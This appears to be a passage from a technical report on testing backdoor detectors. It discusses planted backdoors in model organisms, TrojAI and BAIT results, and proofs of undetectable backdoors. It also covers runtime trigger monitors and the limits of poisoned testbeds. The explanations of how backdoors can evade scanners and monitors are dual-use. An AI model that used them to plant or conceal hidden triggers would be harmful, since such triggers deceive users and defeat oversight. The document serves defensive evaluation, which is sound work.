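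Each version needs several organisms, with training examples from different sources, since the source alone can change how easy the behaviour is to find. Small models make it practical to train this many. The tester can repeat the most informative cases on a large model and on a second base model. If the audit uses a clean base model, repeating the audit without it will show how much the result depends on having it.

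Several measurements before and after the audit guard against the problems that these experiments ran into:

| Time | Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | How often the bank appears with the trigger, without it and on borderline topics such as savings | A weak backdoor, or a model that recommends the bank to everyone |
| Before | How often the organism admits to the behaviour when asked | An audit that one direct question could replace |
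| During | The same audit on clean counterparts | Accusations that would fit any model |
| After | How often the bank still appears with the trigger, if the audit changed the weights | An audit that erased the behaviour |
| After | Confessions from organisms that still have the behaviour, counted separately | Confessions to something the model no longer does |

Narrowly trained organisms remain useful as a minimum standard. An audit that cannot find an undiluted behaviour when it has access to the base model is unlikely to find a diluted one without that access. An attacker who uploads an altered copy of a public model could also realistically use narrow training. A company mainly concerned about such copies can therefore give these organisms more weight than a laboratory auditing a model it trained itself.

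## What a result on planted backdoors says about real ones

Suppose a company scans a downloaded model with a detector that found 95% of the planted backdoors in a test, and the detector raises no alarm. To conclude that the model has no backdoor, the company must make assumptions about real attackers, and a test on planted backdoors can check few of them.

### From a good score to a clean model

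The company has to make four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Real triggers resemble the planted ones | The tester used fixed phrases, and the attacker used a topic |
| Attackers plant backdoors in the same way | The tester poisoned the training data, and the attacker edited the weights |
| The company's model resembles the test models | The test models were small and came from one training recipe |
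| Somebody knows how common backdoors are | Nobody has a reliable count of backdoors outside tests |

The company can do without the assumption about how common backdoors are if it asks only how much a pass changes the odds. The odds are the chance that the model has a backdoor divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − true positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

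Say the detector flags 5% of clean models. It catches 95% of backdoors that resemble the planted ones and 5% of all others, which is no better than flagging models at random. The value of a pass then depends on how many real backdoors resemble the planted ones:

| Real backdoors that resemble the planted ones | Overall true positive rate | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 19 |
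| 90% | 86% | 6.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 0% | 5% | 1 |

If only one real backdoor in ten is of an unfamiliar kind, a pass loses almost two thirds of its value, because the unfamiliar backdoors account for most of the misses. Planting more backdoors of the familiar kinds would measure the 95% more precisely but would not help estimate the share in the left-hand column.

### What TrojAI concluded after six years

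TrojAI produced the most evidence on how detectors perform on new triggers and new kinds of model. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis became much less effective on large networks, where the traces of a backdoor were statistically insignificant.

The results for trigger inversion varied a lot between teams. Purdue University's detectors had ROC-AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00 in the 12 rounds listed for them, while those from Indiana University Bloomington ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 over eight rounds. In the image round of February 2021, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. The list may leave out rounds in which trigger inversion failed.

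The Purdue team won on large language models with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for continuations to which the model assigns high probability after many unrelated prompts.

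BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC on both versions of the April 2024 round. Its developers built it for the first version and did not adjust it for the second. They report an average of 0.98 in tests on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five alternatives, but they had fine-tuned 110 of those models themselves. BAIT also relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response, and a backdoor that makes a chatbot subtly biased, in different words each time, does not produce one.

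Detection methods transferred poorly between domains. SRI International's inversion detectors had perfect scores in two rounds on reinforcement-learning agents in 2023, but scored 0.71 on classifiers of network traffic in February 2024. The teams adapted their methods to each domain, so adaptation doesn't always prevent such a drop. The general finding rests mainly on the teams' experience, because a detector built for images usually can't run on text.

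Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, although some treatments scored well. In a June 2024 round on image classifiers, one SRI method reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures) and cut attack success to 7%. Simple weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52 in the same round. The SRI method corrects the network's internal signals as it runs, which leaves the backdoor in the weights. SRI had trained the method on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers.

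Even if a treatment removed every planted backdoor in tests, a real defender couldn't be sure it had worked on their own model. A tester can enter the planted trigger after the treatment to check whether the backdoor still works. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can confirm only that the model still does its ordinary work.

Several other statements in the report's summary and lessons have very different kinds of support:

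| Statement | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combining detectors from several teams works better than combining one team's detectors | Finding | Tests on TrojAI's models, though the benefit of combining detectors varied on holdout data |
| Detectors are more sensitive to training settings than to architecture or dataset | Finding | Analyses of many rounds, mostly with familiar architectures |
| TrojAI overcame the problem of natural backdoors | Doubtful | Reese and colleagues also call for new methods to tell natural backdoors from planted ones |
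| Large language models make traditional detection obsolete | Judgement | Few tests with abstract triggers, and perfect scores in one round with fixed phrases |
| Organisations need a dedicated team or a certification body to test AI models | Recommendation | No experiment on how many backdoors such bodies would find |
| Organisations should combine checks on a model's origin, input filters and monitoring | Recommendation | No measurement of the combination |

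The recommendations may well be sensible. Checking where a model came from is useful whatever a detector's hit rate is. But TrojAI doesn't show how much these measures reduce a company's risk.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some limits would remain even if testers planted every attack they could think of. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that certain backdoors are undetectable to any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their two main results differ in what the defender can see.

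In the black-box case, where the defender sees only outputs, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm finds an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the tampering from a defender who can read the network, so such a defender might still notice it.

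In the white-box case, the defender sees the whole network and its training data but still can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). It covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer whose weights are random. In most networks, training adjusts all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such backdoors could survive such training.

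Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one of the two white-box constructions, someone without the attacker's secret can efficiently find input changes that are even more effective than the attacker's. The backdoor therefore gives the attacker no special power, even though it is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues strengthen the white-box result in three ways. Their backdoors work in deep networks, they give the attacker a power that nobody else can efficiently obtain, and even a defender with unlimited computing power can hardly detect them. Only the attacker's exclusive power still depends on a cryptographic assumption. The networks must have a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences very much, and whole-number inputs.

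Unlike the sticker on a stop sign, the backdoor also lets the attacker change an input a lot while the network's output stays almost the same. An attacker might use this to make a system treat two very different pictures as a match.

A small chance of detection remains. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the largest possible difference between a detector's true and false positive rates is roughly:

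detection advantage ≈ √(m ÷ n)

This formula leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the advantage is about 0.1, so a detector facing equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks would be right about 55% of the time. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues used n = 784 and m = 256, which gives an advantage of about 0.57. A detector could then be right nearly 80% of the time, so the formula offers the attacker little protection at that size. They left exact estimates for particular networks to later work.

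These proofs imply that no score on planted backdoors can show that a detector would find every possible backdoor. They don't show how many real attackers would use such methods, or that a backdoor in an ordinary chatbot is undetectable.

Testers could also use the white-box backdoors as a control. If an efficient detector clearly separates clean networks from networks with a backdoor it should not be able to detect, it has probably detected a difference in how the tester made the two groups.

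Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detection. A customer could demand proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, using fairly chosen random numbers. The customer could also average the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. Averaging can neutralise a trigger that changes the input by less than a chosen amount, but an attacker who knows the amount can use a larger change. Further training is less dependable, because an attacker can build some backdoored networks that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

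### Catching the trigger while the model runs

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study this task because of the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues. They define it as a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and how often each input occurs.
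2. Chance picks the trigger from those inputs.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function they receive. If they have unlimited computing power, their best guaranteed chance of winning is:

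chance of winning = max(½, 1 − c · d · ε)

Here c stays between two fixed limits, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The defender does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

In this defence, the defender takes a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs, learns a new function from it and uses the new function to predict the output for the input in question. They repeat this with fresh samples and take the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's output, they reject the input.

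Suppose the backdoor affects one input in 10,000. Samples of about 2,000 inputs would then usually contain no affected inputs, so most of the new functions would not learn the backdoor. With a VC dimension of 10 and enough votes, the defender would lose at most about 1.5% of games. But a network with a million weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, and the guarantee would then cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

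The general version of this defence takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them can only be reached after many questions, so the defender only has to count the questions the tree asks about an input.

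For other classes, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. One example is the class of all programs up to a reasonable size, where the attacker can scramble the backdoored program so that reading it doesn't help. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, although a trained network may be hard to read for other reasons.

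The results are a reason to evaluate input monitors separately from model scanners, because a monitor may succeed where a scanner cannot. They also depend on the game's rule that the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. Real attackers do choose their own triggers, so detecting randomly drawn ones is an easier test than a monitor will face in use.

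### Why poisoned testbeds miss the hardest cases

Most testbeds plant backdoors by poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this method can't produce the hardest cases. The paper considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either.

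Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

This is only limited comfort to a defender. If the attacker used 500 triggered texts, the defender may also need about 500, and a company that has just downloaded a model has no triggered texts. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

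The backdoor constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues don't rely on poisoned labels. A testbed that plants all its backdoors by poisoning labels therefore contains none of these, however many triggers and models it has, and its benchmark scores don't measure how well a defence works against them.

### Are planted tests worth trusting?

The best argument for planted tests is that nothing else provides measured error rates. Scanning public models produces alarms that nobody can verify, and the proofs cover idealised attackers. Without planted tests, a company choosing a detector would have to rely on the reasoning of the detector's developers. Planted tests have also exposed many weaknesses that such reasoning missed. For example, some detectors failed when an attacker trained a model for longer.

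A sceptic can reply that these error rates mostly reflect which attacks the testers thought to plant. Testers plant attacks they have read about, and developers have read the same papers. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early TrojAI rounds used simple attacks, and that the programme explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. It did not cover speech, advanced reasoning models or agents built on language models. The standard benchmarks also don't include some attacks published in 2026, such as the one in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

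Sceptics are right to doubt that a high hit rate on planted backdoors will carry over to real ones, because real attackers can use backdoors the tester didn't try. Their doubts are less convincing when a detector fails. If it misses a working backdoor that anyone can plant with public code, a real attacker can use the same one, however unimaginative the test was.

The two sides disagree about how well a defence transfers to attacks that its developers and testers did not design, and testers could measure this. Several independent teams could each build a family of backdoors, along with their own clean models, without sharing code or plans. The developers would submit a final version of the defence before seeing any of the teams' models. If the hit rate on the new families stayed close to the published one, the sceptic's objection would be much weaker. If it fell to the false positive rate,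 the published figure would apply only to the original tester's backdoors.

A detector that learns from examples of backdoored models seems to depend more on the tester's choices than one that searches for a general property, such as a small trigger or a fixed response. TrojAI offers partial evidence for this. In the object-detection round whose test models had new triggers, trigger inversion held up much better than Huster and colleagues' weight classifier. BAIT's success on the second version of the language-model round also supports inversion. But NIST made the models for both rounds, so this is weaker evidence than independent teams could provide.

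The number of families would matter more than the number of models. A defence would have to succeed on 29 families in a row to show with 95% confidence that it handles at least 90% of such families. Even then, the teams would have read many of the same papers, so their families would be less varied than 29 independent ones.

### Wording for a pass and a failure

Testers can avoid most overstatements by naming what they planted and keeping the result for the defence separate from the verdict on a particular model. Take a detector tested on 60 backdoored and 60 clean traffic-sign classifiers:

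| Result | Wording a tester can defend | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does well | "It flagged 57 of 60 models with patch triggers planted by poisoning (95% interval 86% to 99%) and 2 of 60 clean models (0.4% to 11.5%). We did not test other triggers or edited weights." | "It finds 95% of backdoors." |
| The detector does badly | "It missed 48 of 60 models whose backdoors we had confirmed, using settings chosen on other models. Do not rely on it against this attack." | "It does not work." |
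| A supplier's model passes | "We found no sign of the kinds of backdoor that this detector caught in our tests. Other kinds may be present." | "The model has no backdoor." |
| A supplier's model fails | "The model scored above a threshold that 2 of 60 clean models also exceeded. Investigate before using it." | "The supplier planted a backdoor." |

When reporting a verdict on a supplier's model, the tester should also say how closely that model resembles the test models. If the detector has only been tested on small classifiers and the supplier's model is a large one, the tester should say that the measured rates may not apply. If the model passes, the tester should date the report, because someone may publish a new attack soon afterwards.

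When the original weights are available, the tester can add stronger evidence by comparing the model with them. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher who recommends this comparison, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". If the two files match exactly, the tester can state that nobody has changed the weights since the developer released them. This conclusion doesn't depend on a hit rate from planted backdoors, but it doesn't cover anything the developer put into the model before the release.
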